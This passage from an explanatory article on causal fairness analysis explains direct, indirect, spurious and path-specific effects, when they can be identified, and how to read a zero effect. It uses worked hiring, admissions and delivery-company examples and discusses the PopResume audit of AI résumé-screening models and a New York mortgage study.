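If equal numbers of men and women apply, 45% of all applicants are qualified, and the WCDE is 0.45 × (−20) = −9 points. The averages for the different weights are:

| Source of the weights | Share qualified | Average direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Men, P(m \| x₀), as in the NDE | 60% | −12 |
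| All applicants, P(m), as in the WCDE | 45% | −9 |
| Women, P(m \| x₁) | 30% | −6 |

The employer behaves the same way in every row. The WCDE also changes with the mix of applicants. If 80% of applicants were men, 54% of all applicants would be qualified and the WCDE would be −10.8, even though the employer's behaviour had not changed. An auditor who compares two employers, or one employer in two years, should therefore also compare the separate controlled direct effects, or use the same weights for both WCDEs.

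When there are confounders, the weights differ in another way. The natural direct effect weights each mediator value by its probability in the reference group at each level of the confounders, P(m | x₀, c). The WCDE formula in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LD3, multiplies P(m) by P(c), as if M and C were independent. If C is age and M is years of experience, the average then gives weight to impossible combinations, such as being 22 years old with 20 years of experience.

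Maasch and colleagues still prefer the WCDE because the controlled direct effect requires fewer untestable assumptions and less knowledge of the graph than the natural one. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, which is to find out whether there is any direct effect, but less so if the size of the effect matters.

### Including the spurious part

All of these measures describe what happens when X changes, so they leave out any part of the gap that comes from common causes. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an extreme example. A company hires only highly educated people, and education makes people less religious. The company ends up hiring every non-believer and no believers, even though religion has no effect on anyone's chances. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects were all within 2 points of zero,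 while the gap was 100 points.

Zhang and Bareinboim's solution was to define three counterfactual effects, two of which apply to a particular group, X = x:

- The counterfactual direct effect, DE(x₀ → x₁ | x) = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀)) | X = x] − E[Y(x₀) | X = x], is the natural direct effect among people who actually belong to group x.
- The counterfactual indirect effect, IE(x₀ → x₁ | x) = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁)) | X = x] − E[Y(x₀) | X = x], is the natural indirect effect among the same people.
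- The counterfactual spurious effect, SE(x₀ → x₁) = E[Y(x₀) | X = x₁] − E[Y | X = x₀], compares the two groups as they would be if both had the value x₀. Any difference that remains must come from something other than the influence of X.

Their causal explanation formula adds these up to the observed gap:

E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀] = DE(x₀ → x₁ | x₀) − IE(x₁ → x₀ | x₀) − SE(x₁ → x₀)

The reversed arrows and minus signs appear for the same reason as in Pearl's theorem. The formula holds for any decision rule and any distribution of the variables.

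To see it at work, suppose the employer in the hiring example also prefers applicants over 40 and hires them at a rate 10 points higher than the table gives, whatever their sex or qualifications. Among the applicants, 70% of men and 40% of women are over 40, and age is unrelated to qualifications within each sex. The employer now hires 61% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 21 points. The formula goes from one rate to the other in three steps:

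| Group | Hiring rate | Change | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men as they are | 61% | | |
| The same men, treated as women | 49% | −12 | Direct |
| The same men, also with women's qualifications | 43% | −6 | Indirect |
| Women as they are | 40% | −3 | Spurious |

The last step replaces the men with women, who are younger on average. Sex does not change anyone's age, so these 3 points are not an effect of sex. They may still matter legally, since a preference for older applicants puts women at a disadvantage here.

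Like the formula for the total effect, this one has a second version that starts from the other group. In this example it gives −6 direct, −12 indirect and −3 spurious. The two versions correspond to different ways of ending the unequal treatment. If the employer treated women as it treats men, the direct part in the second version would disappear and the gap would shrink from 21 points to 15. If it treated men as it treats women, the direct part in the first version would disappear and the gap would shrink to 9.

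Zhang and Bareinboim use the formula this way to compare policies. In one simulated model, the gap is 35.2 points. Removing the direct path would reduce it to 27.7 points, removing the indirect path to 30.6, and removing the spurious path to 12.1. In that case, a campaign against direct discrimination would do little to close the gap, even if it were justified.

The effects can also offset each other and leave only a small gap. In another of their simulations, the gap was under 1 point even though the direct effect was −81 points, because an indirect effect of almost the same size offset it. Makhlouf and colleagues give a small example in which women have a direct disadvantage of one-sixth and an equal spurious advantage that offsets it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) used the three counterfactual effects to study how race influences recidivism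 scores.

### Choosing a measure

Some audits do not need a size at all. The structural direct criterion (SDC), which Plečko and Bareinboim defined in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, is a yes-or-no property of the graph:

SDC = 1 if X is a parent of Y, and 0 if it is not

Two invented admission rules illustrate the SDC. Both produce a 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates. Under the first rule, science departments admit applicants at a rate 70 points higher than arts departments, and men are 20 points more likely to apply to science. The gap is 0.2 × 70 = 14 points, but the rule ignores sex, so the SDC is 0. The second rule ignores the department and adds 14 points to every man's chance of admission, so the SDC is 1.

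The criterion has no scale. It is 1 for an employer who penalises women by half a point and for one who never hires them. Which measure to use depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Measure | What the auditor wants to know | Value in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | How much sex affects hiring by any route, including unequal access to qualifications | −18 |
| CDE(m) | How differently the employer treats men and women with a given qualification, or would under a policy that gave everyone the same one | −20 and 0 |
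| WCDE | How large the direct effect is on average across all applicants | −9 |
| NDE | How men would fare if they kept their qualifications but were treated as women | −12 |
| NIE | How men would fare if they had women's qualifications but were still treated as men | −12 |
| Counterfactual effects | How much of the observed gap is direct, indirect or spurious | −12, −6 and 0 |
| SDC | Whether the employer responds to sex at all | 1 |

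Pearl suggested that the indirect effect could predict the gap that would remain if an employer could no longer learn applicants' sex, which would be 12 points in the hiring example. But this assumes that the employer would treat everyone as it used to treat men. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the employer instead hired qualified applicants of either sex at their current average rate, about 63%, the remaining gap would be 10 points.

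These averages don't show whether a rejected woman would have got the job as a man. *Causal Fairness Analysis* covers such cases by restricting the total effect to people with a particular outcome, here the 64% of women whom the employer rejected. If every woman who was hired would also have been hired as a man, then 18 of every 64 rejected women (28%) would have been hired had they been men. Many of those 18 would have been hired only because, as men, they would have obtained the qualification. If the women keep their own qualifications and only the employer's treatment changes, the figure is 6 in 64 (9%), under the same kind of assumption.

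### Whether a direct effect can be zero when the arrow exists

If the controlled, natural or counterfactual direct effect is nonzero, X is a parent of Y. Maasch and colleagues write that the converse also holds, but X can be a parent of Y even when these effects are zero. An auditor therefore can't determine the SDC from a zero effect.

If X is not a parent of Y, changing X while holding the mediators fixed cannot change anyone's outcome, so every difference in the definitions of direct effect is zero, as is every average of those differences. A true non-zero direct effect therefore proves that the arrow from X to Y exists. Zhang and Bareinboim state only this implication for their own measures.

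These measures can all be zero even when sex directly affects decisions, because they are averages. Suppose an employer sends each application at random to one of two recruiters, who handle equal numbers. Both hire 50% of men, but one hires 60% of women and the other hires 40%. Being a woman raises the chance of being hired by 10 percentage points with the first recruiter and lowers it by 10 with the second. The gap between men's and women's overall hiring rates is therefore zero, as are the total effect and every direct effect averaged over the two recruiters. The SDC is still 1, because both recruiters respond to sex.

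Maasch and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in the same paper, warning that controlled direct effects may cancel out in the WCDE and advising caution about zeros. In the corresponding comparison in their 2024 preprint, they claimed only that all three measures are zero when there is no arrow, which is correct.

Measuring effects within subgroups can reveal an effect that a measure for the whole population misses. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a start-up that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. The natural direct effect across all applicants is zero. The direct effect is a little under 4 points among female applicants, who are younger on average, and 20 points within each age group. Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if it can be zero only when the other is zero too. Measures within age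 groups are therefore more powerful than the measure for the whole population.

The natural direct effect can be zero without positive and negative effects cancelling out. In Pearl's example, a treatment works only with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when treated. The natural direct effect is measured with aspirin intake held at its untreated level of zero, so the treatment does nothing.

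The natural direct and indirect effects can both be zero even when the total effect is not. Suppose a company promotes 40% of its staff, except that it promotes only 20% of women who have taken parental leave. It would not penalise a man for taking leave, but no man has taken any. If 30% of women have, the company promotes 34% of women, and the total effect of being a woman rather than a man is −6 percentage points. With men as the baseline, the natural direct effect is zero because men take no leave, and women who take no leave are also promoted at 40%. The natural indirect effect is zero because men would still be promoted at 40% if they took leave as often as women do. The 6-point gap comes from the combination of being a woman and having taken leave.

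Two experts could then use Pearl's theorem to reach opposite conclusions. One would combine the zero direct effect with the reversed indirect effect and attribute all 6 points to leave, while the other would combine the zero indirect effect with the reversed direct effect and attribute all 6 to direct discrimination. The promotion records include no men who took leave, so the records alone could not show how the company would treat one.

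### How to read a zero

An auditor who finds a direct effect clearly different from zero can conclude that the arrow exists, provided the assumptions behind the estimate hold. If the estimate is near zero, the auditor should check further before reporting that there is no direct discrimination.

The most useful check is to estimate the direct effect separately for each value of the mediators and confounders, and for each recruiter or office if the data include them. The auditor should also repeat the calculation starting from the other group. This would have revealed the penalty for parental leave if the auditor had known how men were assumed to be treated. A direct effect of zero in one subgroup is no more conclusive than an average of zero. In another example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a company correctly says in its defense that it treats men and women with more than 20 years of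 education equally, but the direct effect across all applicants is about 9 points.

Sample size also limits which effects an auditor can detect. With 1,000 applications divided equally between the two recruiters and between men and women, the overall effect would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. For each recruiter the margin would be about 9 points, just small enough to detect a 10-point effect. Dividing the data further would soon make the margins too wide to be useful and would produce some large effects by chance, so the auditor should choose the subgroups in advance and correct for their number, as Bickel and colleagues did for Berkeley's departments.

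If all the subgroup estimates are near zero and precise, the auditor can report that any direct effect in those subgroups is probably smaller than the margin of error. If they are imprecise, the audit has neither found direct discrimination nor ruled it out.

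## Measuring the effect along chosen paths

The indirect effect combines the influence of X through all the mediators, so an auditor can miss an unfair path if a fair one offsets it. A path-specific effect measures the influence of X along only the paths the auditor chooses.

Suppose the delivery company starts using software to score its applicants. The score and the two mediators follow these rules:

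| Variable | How it depends on the others |
|---|---|
| Distance from the city centre | 4 km, plus 4 km for Black applicants |
| Driving experience | 6 years, minus a quarter of a year per km, plus 1 year for Black applicants |
| Score | 50 points, plus 4 per year of experience, minus 1 per km, minus 2 for Black applicants |

The rules for distance and experience give averages, and individual applicants differ from them. People who live farther out have less experience because most driving jobs are in the centre. The auditor has labelled experience as job-related and distance as a proxy for race.

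White applicants average 66 points and Black applicants 60. Race affects the score through experience in two ways that cancel out, so both groups average 5 years of experience, and experience seems to play no part in the gap.

### Changing race along some paths only

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation as two passes through the graph. In both passes, the auditor computes each variable after its causes and keeps each person's individual factors the same. In the first pass, the auditor sets race to white and computes everything else as usual. In the second, the auditor sets race to Black and recomputes each variable. Arrows on a chosen path transmit the new value of the variable they start from, while all other arrows transmit the value from the first pass.

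The path-specific effect for a set of paths π is the difference between the two average outcomes:

PSE(π) = E[Y(x₁ along π, x₀ along all other paths)] − E[Y(x₀)]

If the auditor chooses the two paths that go through distance, the passes give these averages:

| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 km | 8 km |
| Experience | 5 years | 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 years |
| Score | 66 | 50 + 4 × 4 − 8 = 58 |

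In the second pass, experience changes with the new distance but not with the new race, so the extra year for Black applicants is not added. The score does not change directly with the new race either, so there is no 2-point deduction. The effect through distance is 58 − 66 = −8 points.

The same procedure works for each path separately:

| Path | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Race → score | −2 |
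| Race → experience → score | +4 |
| Race → distance → score | −4 |
| Race → distance → experience → score | −4 |
| All four | −6 |

The first row is the natural direct effect and the last is the total effect. The four effects add up to the total here because the rules are linear.

The two paths through distance are hard to separate. To measure race → distance → score alone, the auditor has to imagine a person whose score is calculated as if they lived 8 km out, but with the experience they would have if they lived 4 km out. The auditor can calculate this effect from the rules above, but often can't do so from data alone.

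### Choosing the unfair paths

In this example, people would disagree most about the last path, race → distance → experience → score. Experience matters for the job, but some Black applicants have less of it because of where they live. Whether this path counts as unfair depends on the definition of fairness.

In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) use two sets of paths. The direct set contains only the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. The indirect set contains every causal path through at least one "redlining" attribute, meaning one whose use cannot be justified. In their loan example, zip code is a redlining attribute, while the path through income is acceptable. If distance is a redlining attribute for the delivery company, the disputed path is unfair and indirect discrimination is 8 points. Zhang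 et al. report discrimination when an effect exceeds a threshold, such as 5 percentage points for a yes-or-no decision. They check the effect in both directions to cover discrimination against either group.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed two definitions of discrimination that start from opposite assumptions. Under "unresolved discrimination", every path is suspect unless it goes through a resolving variable, meaning one that the attribute influences in a way the auditor accepts. If experience is a resolving variable, the disputed path is acceptable, and only race → score and race → distance → score remain suspect, with a combined effect of −6 points.

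Under "proxy discrimination", every path is acceptable unless it goes through a variable the auditor has marked as a proxy. The auditor tests whether intervening on the proxy changes the decision. Moving everyone 4 km farther out would lower scores by 8 points, half of them through lost experience, so the test again includes the disputed path. But it would miss the 2-point deduction for race, which does not go through a proxy. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls this approach the "benevolent viewpoint", because the auditor does not presume that the attribute's influence is unfair.

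*State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) considers proxy discrimination easier to manage because there are fewer paths to check. But an auditor who forgets to mark a proxy will miss the discrimination that goes through it. Forgetting a resolving variable instead raises a false alarm, which the employer has a strong incentive to challenge.

An audit report also needs to define "proxy". *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys earlier uses of the term and finds no single clear definition. Some uses depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on the decision-maker's intentions.

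### Rules for groups and for individuals

All the effects calculated so far are averages. An applicant with a complaint will want to know about one decision, which requires other definitions that apply to individuals.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision rule fair if each person would have the same chance of each outcome had their protected attribute been different. To check this, an auditor estimates a person's background factors from their data, changes the attribute, and recomputes everything the attribute affects.

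Hiding the attribute from a model may not help. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge that group. If preference for red is the sum of an effect of race and an effect of aggressiveness, a model that also uses the driver's race can subtract the effect of race, and the insurer can charge only for aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues, who give this example, prove that in a linear model of this kind, ordinary regression on both variables is counterfactually fair, while regression on colour alone is not.

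Their basic definition treats every path from the attribute as unfair. A supplement gives a path-dependent version, in which variables that are not on any unfair path keep their actual values. If sex → admission is the only unfair path in the Berkeley case, this version keeps each applicant's department fixed and requires that a man and a woman who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission.

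Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, make a finer correction. They remove only the part of each variable that came along an unfair path. To see the difference, take a Black applicant to the delivery company who lives 10 km out, has 7 years of experience and scores 66. She lives 2 km farther out than the average Black applicant, and she has 2.5 years more experience than the rules predict for her race and distance. Suppose the unfair paths are the direct one and the two through distance:

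| | Actual values | Kusner and colleagues | Chiappa and Gillam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 km | 6 km | 6 km |
| Experience | 7 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| Score | 66 | 72 | 76 |

Both corrections keep her individual differences of 2 km and 2.5 years. Kusner and colleagues' correction recomputes distance and experience as if she were white, because both variables are on an unfair path. Each 2 km cut from her distance adds half a year of experience on average, but she loses the extra year that Black applicants have. Chiappa and Gillam let her keep that year because it came along the fair path race → experience, so her corrected score is 4 points higher than under Kusner and colleagues' correction.

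In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) use population averages instead. They define discrimination as an effect along certain paths and constrain that effect when they train a prediction model. According to Chiappa and Gillam, such a model has to average over every variable that the attribute affects along an unfair path. For the delivery company, these variables are distance and experience, so all applicants of the same race would get the same prediction. Chiappa and Gillam's method keeps more information about each person, but it depends more on the causal model being accurate. If the true racial difference in distance were 2 km instead of 4, the applicant's corrected score would be wrong by 4 points.

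Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, showed that many of these definitions come from two choices, which paths to include and whose data to condition on:

| | All paths | Direct path | Paths through redlining attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | Total effect | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
| People with the same recorded characteristics | Counterfactual fairness | Individual direct discrimination | Individual indirect discrimination |

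The general definition of fairness requires the effect along the selected paths to be zero, or within a chosen tolerance, for the selected people. A population average is suitable for assessing a claim that a scoring system disadvantages a group, but it cannot settle an individual complaint. Effects measured for individuals come closer to settling one but require stronger assumptions about how each person's data arose.

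### PopResume, an audit of résumé-screening models

Yu and colleagues used path-specific effects to audit AI models that score résumés. Real résumé collections rarely record race or sex, so researchers often put new names on existing résumés, but this breaks the usual links between those attributes and qualifications. To preserve the links, Yu and colleagues used US population statistics to generate 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

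Sex, race, age, state and education came from a 2023 census survey of workers aged 18 to 44. Years of experience came from a household survey, and first names and surnames came from government name records. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé.

Four language models scored the résumés as text, and four vision-language models scored them as images, with and without a synthetic photo. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, so the results describe systems from 2025 or earlier. Scores ran from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format made 120 cases.

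Yu and colleagues split the indirect effect in two. The qualification path goes through education and experience. The name-and-address path includes any effect that goes through a name or address, even if that effect then goes through qualifications.

The size of each part can depend on which one the analyst changes first. Suppose a model treats everyone as men, and these are its average scores:

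| | Women's names and addresses | Men's names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 60 | 62 |
| Men's qualifications | 64 | 70 |

The whole indirect effect is 10 points. If the analyst changes qualifications first, qualifications account for 4 points and names and addresses account for the other 6. In the opposite order, names and addresses account for 2 points and qualifications for 8. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 6 points for qualifications and 4 for names and addresses.

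The averaged parts always add up to the indirect effect, and both orders count equally. But an average may not match the result of any actual change. In this example, an employer who gave women's résumés men's names and addresses would see a change of 2 or 6 points, depending on the qualifications, not the average of 4. Averaging also doesn't settle which way the arrows between mediators point. The formulas assume that address can affect qualifications but not the reverse, although people often move to another state after getting a degree.

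Yu and colleagues describe five patterns, each with an example below. The numbers are in points, and positive numbers mean an advantage for men or white applicants. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Pattern | Cases | Example | Direct | Qualifications | Name and address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé does not state race or sex | 49 of 80 | Sex, accountants, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 5.25 | 2.03 | −6.21 | 1.08 |
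| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 | Sex, software developers, GPT-4o-mini | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 | −0.03* |
| Only qualifications matter | 6 of 120 | Sex, teachers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09* | 0.83 | 0.05* | 0.98 |
| Only name and address matter | 6 of 120 | Race, software developers, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | −0.06* | 0.05* | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| Both indirect paths matter | 53 of 120 | Sex, software developers, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11* | 2.76 | −1.46 | 1.19 |

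The GPT-4o-mini case fits three of these overlapping patterns. Its total effect is practically zero, so an auditor who compared only overall scores would have missed effects in both directions.

The counts include any effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero, which, with thousands of résumés per occupation, can include very small ones. One of the 49 direct effects, that of race among construction labourers, is 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. The counts therefore do not show how often a model's bias would change who gets an interview.

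The 49 direct effects are also hard to interpret. Without a photo, sex and race can affect these résumés only through names, addresses, education and experience. If the analysis held all of those fixed in full detail, the direct effect would have to be zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer sex or race from details such as names and then use that information, but an effect produced this way goes through those details.

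The estimates probably differ from zero because the analysis sorted names, states and education levels into broad groups, which leaves differences within each group. The data also include few men with typically female names, so the effect of being male is hard to separate from the effect of having a male name. The results for sex fit this explanation. In all eight cases without photos where the direct effect exceeded 2 points in either direction, the name-and-address effect was similar in size and opposite in sign. For the accountants in the table, the two effects add up to about −1 point, which is probably a better estimate of how the model responded to signs of sex other than qualifications.

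The photo results are easier to interpret, because a photo can reveal sex or race without going through a name or a qualification. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was for construction labourers scored by the vision-language model InternVL2-8B, where the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points.

The synthetic data omit some of the ways discrimination can occur. First names depend on sex and age but not on race, so the data lack the distinctively Black first names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. The address is only a state, and the analysis groups states into four regions, so the analysis cannot detect redlining between neighbourhoods. The fixed rules also leave out most differences in writing style and career history. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a known bias, but they suggest doing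 so by building models with a deliberate bias along one path.

### Path-specific effects as rules for decisions

Many of these definitions also serve as rules for building fair systems, which must keep the effect along unfair paths at zero. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what happens when a system follows such rules exactly.

In the main example, a college has 100,000 hypothetical applicants and room for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities on average. Opportunities affect both preparation for college and test scores, but the admissions committee sees only race and test score. A fairness rule prohibits any effect along the path race → opportunities → test score → admission. The rule applies separately to each combination of race and test score.

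The only policy that satisfies this rule is a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. If the highest chance of admission is, say, 80%, some applicants have that chance. Had their race been different along the unfair path, they might have had any of the possible scores, because race affects different people's scores differently. The rule requires their average chance in that case to be 80% too. Since nobody's chance is above 80%, the average can reach 80% only if everyone in the other group has an 80% chance. The same argument starting from the other group shows that everyone in the first group also has an 80% chance. The college has room for half the applicants, so the chance they all share can be at most 50%.

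The college could improve on a lottery by admitting the top-scoring half of each group, which would keep the racial mix the same and produce more graduates. If it then admitted slightly more people from the disadvantaged group and slightly fewer from the other, it could have both more graduates and more diversity than the lottery. The lottery is therefore strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that another feasible policy is better in every stakeholder's view.

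Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, for almost every population in which a path-specific rule applies, any policy that satisfies the rule could be improved on, even when the rule does not force a lottery. An efficient policy, meaning one that cannot be improved on, admits people above a cut-off in each group, so the college can adjust only one number per group. The rule imposes a separate requirement for each kind of applicant, and there are more requirements than cut-offs. An efficient policy can therefore satisfy them all only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would make it violate at least one.

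The theorem has several conditions:

- The stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.
- The rule must apply separately to at least two kinds of applicant. The theorem does not cover a rule that only sets one population-wide average to zero.
- The value of admitting a person must vary smoothly across the population, and so must its combination with the value that person would have had if their race had been different along the unfair paths.

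In this example, a ban on the direct effect alone does not meet the last condition, because changing race would leave the test score unchanged. Such a ban only requires equal chances for people with equal scores, so the college could still select on scores. The lottery result also has exceptions. If race changed everyone's score by exactly 10 points, the college could satisfy the rule with cut-offs 10 points apart. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by score.

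The stakeholders in the theorem judge a policy only by its results, such as how many people graduate and which groups they come from. Someone who thinks it is wrong for unequal schooling to decide admissions, whatever the results, could still prefer the lottery. The theorem shows that following the rule leads to worse results, but not that the rule is never worth following.

An auditor can also use a path-specific effect for diagnosis without making it a constraint. Kusner and colleagues similarly note that a measure can suit the assessment of an existing decision process without being a natural guide for designing a new one. Zhang and colleagues use separate algorithms to detect discrimination and to remove it. If the delivery company learns that its applicants lose 8 points through distance, it could compare the likely results of removing distance from the score, giving less weight to experience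 or training new drivers, instead of holding a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues also recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences, which requires causal reasoning.

A measure becomes a constraint once an audit has a pass mark. If a regulator rejects any system with an effect above 5 points, employers will design their systems to stay below that threshold. The theorem covers a requirement of exactly zero effect. A tolerance is less restrictive and may leave room for efficient policies. How much room depends on the population, so the regulator should estimate the loss of efficiency before setting the threshold.

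## Checking whether the data can answer the question

The examples so far had known rules or unconfounded figures, but real records rarely have either. Before estimating an effect, an auditor has to check whether it is identified, meaning that it can be computed from this kind of data under assumptions the auditor is willing to defend.

### How holding a mediator fixed can create apparent discrimination

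Suppose an employer hires every applicant who has a certain practical skill (U) and ignores everything else, including sex (X). Half of the men and half of the women have the skill, but the data don't record it. The data do record whether applicants hold a certificate (M). Among men, 20% of the unskilled and 60% of the skilled have one. Among women, the figures are 60% and 80%. With 200 applicants of each sex, the auditor sees this:

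| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, all applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Hired, with a certificate | 60 of 80 (75%) | 80 of 140 (57%) |
| Hired, without a certificate | 40 of 120 (33%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Among certificate holders, women seem to be at an 18-point disadvantage, although sex has no effect on anyone's chances. The certificate is a collider, because both sex and skill affect it. Unskilled men rarely have one, so a certificate is better evidence of skill in a man than in a woman.

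An auditor who treats the certificate as a mediator would calculate a natural direct effect of 0.4 × (−18) ≈ −7 percentage points, since 40% of men have certificates. The indirect effect would appear to be +7 points. These add up to the true total of zero, so the auditor couldn't detect the error from the figures. A hidden cause of this kind could have concealed discrimination at Berkeley, but here it creates the appearance of discrimination. If the data recorded skill, the auditor could hold it fixed too, and the false effect would disappear.

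### Conditions for each effect

The certificate example violates one of several conditions. In this checklist, C stands for measured confounders that X does not affect:

| Condition | CDE and WCDE | NDE and NIE | Path-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause of X and Y | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| No hidden common cause of a mediator and Y | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| No hidden common cause of X and a mediator | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
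| X does not affect any common cause of M and Y | Not needed, but the formula changes | Needed | Depends on the chosen paths |
| No hidden common cause of two mediators | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to separate them |
| Enough comparable people | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Maasch and colleagues give the conditions for the controlled direct effect. If they hold, the auditor can compare the groups at one value of the mediator within each level of the confounders, then average over the confounders:

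CDE(m) = Σ {E[Y | x₁, m, c] − E[Y | x₀, m, c]} P(c), summed over c

The WCDE averages this over P(m). The natural effects weight the mediator values differently:

NDE = Σ {E[Y | x₁, m, c] − E[Y | x₀, m, c]} P(m | x₀, c) P(c), summed over m and c

NIE = Σ E[Y | x₀, m, c] {P(m | x₁, c) − P(m | x₀, c)} P(c), summed over m and c

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four conditions for these formulas. Three rule out hidden confounding between each pair of X, M and Y. The fourth, cross-world independence, requires that, given C, the outcome a person would have with X = x₁ and M = m is independent of the mediator value the same person would have with X = x₀. No experiment can test this directly, because it involves the same person under two values of X. Pearl notes that measuring the natural direct effect experimentally would require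 testing the same people under both conditions. Measuring the controlled direct effect requires only an experiment that randomizes both X and M.

For a path-specific effect, the formula depends on the graph. At the delivery company, distance from the centre (W) affects driving experience (V), and both affect the score. The effect along race → experience → score, measured for Black applicants, is:

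PSE = E[Y(x₁)] − Σ E[Y | x₁, w, v, c] P(v | x₀, w, c) P(w | x₁, c) P(c), summed over w, v and c

Black applicants average 60 points. The sum gives 56, which would be their average if they had the experience of white applicants who live equally far out. The difference of 4 points matches the earlier calculation from the company's rules.

The auditor also needs at least one measured variable on every indirect and spurious path. If a path has none, its influence appears to be direct. Maasch and colleagues warn that the WCDE can then be nonzero even when there is no direct discrimination, and that no algorithm can recover its true value.

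### The recanting witness

Even with no hidden variables, the effects along some paths can't be separated. In the delivery company's graph, race affects distance, experience and the score, and distance affects the score both directly and through experience. Isolating the path race → distance → score requires two distances for the same person, the new one for the score and the old one for experience. Distance is then called a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who "changes the story", as described in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012).

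The data contain only one of these distances for each person. Suppose a river divides a city, half the applicants of each race live on each side, and every applicant has worked at the depot on their own side. The company hires anyone whose home and former depot are on the same side, so it hires everyone. The effect along race → home → hiring depends on where people would have lived if their race had been different. If everyone would still live where they do now, the effect is zero. If everyone would live across the river, changing their homes but not their depots would leave nobody hired, and the effect would be −100 points. The records would be identical in both cases, and so would the results of any experiment, since nobody can take part as both races.

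Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that an effect along chosen paths is unidentifiable if X affects some variable along a chosen path, and that variable affects Y along both a chosen path and an excluded one. If the graph has no hidden common causes, every other path-specific effect is identifiable. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both treatments affect survival. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so researchers can't isolate the part of AZT's effect that goes through antibiotics. They can isolate the part that goes through painkillers, because headaches affect survival in no other way.

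A quick way to apply the rule is to check what *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes as edge consistency, which requires each arrow leaving X to carry either the old value or the new one, but not both. At the delivery company, the auditor can measure the two distance paths together by changing race only for the arrow race → distance. Separating them would require that arrow to carry both values. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) reaches the same result for a graph of this shape. The direct path and the path through experience alone are identifiable, but the two paths through distance cannot be separated without stronger assumptions. Linear rules are one such assumption, which is why the earlier calculation could separate all four paths. If distance is missing from the data, even the path through experience alone may not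 be identifiable, a harder case that *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies.

The natural direct effect can't be identified from the data for the same reason if experience is the only mediator of interest. Race affects distance, which then confounds the relationship between experience and score. The auditor would need to know the score an applicant would get if they lived where they would if Black but had the experience they would have if white, and that experience depends on where they would live if white.

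The controlled direct effect survives because it sets everyone's experience to the same value, so only one distance per person matters. But the usual formula no longer works. Leaving distance out would generally leave experience and score confounded, while holding it fixed would remove the effect along race → distance → score. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* treats X and M as two interventions in sequence, which leads to a different average:

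E[Y | do(x, m)] = Σ E[Y | x, w, m, c] P(w | x, c) P(c), summed over w and c

This weights each distance by how common it is among all applicants of that race, whatever their experience. With experience set to 5 years, white applicants would average 50 + 20 − 4 = 66 points and Black applicants 50 + 20 − 8 − 2 = 60, a controlled direct effect of −6. Holding distance fixed as well would also be correct, but it would exclude the effect of distance and give −2.

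### A test case: mortgage denials in New York

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, analysed 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 points. The model, which adjusts for features of the census tract, puts the total effect of race at 7.9 points. It attributes 1.9 points to direct discrimination and 6.1 to four mediators: debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

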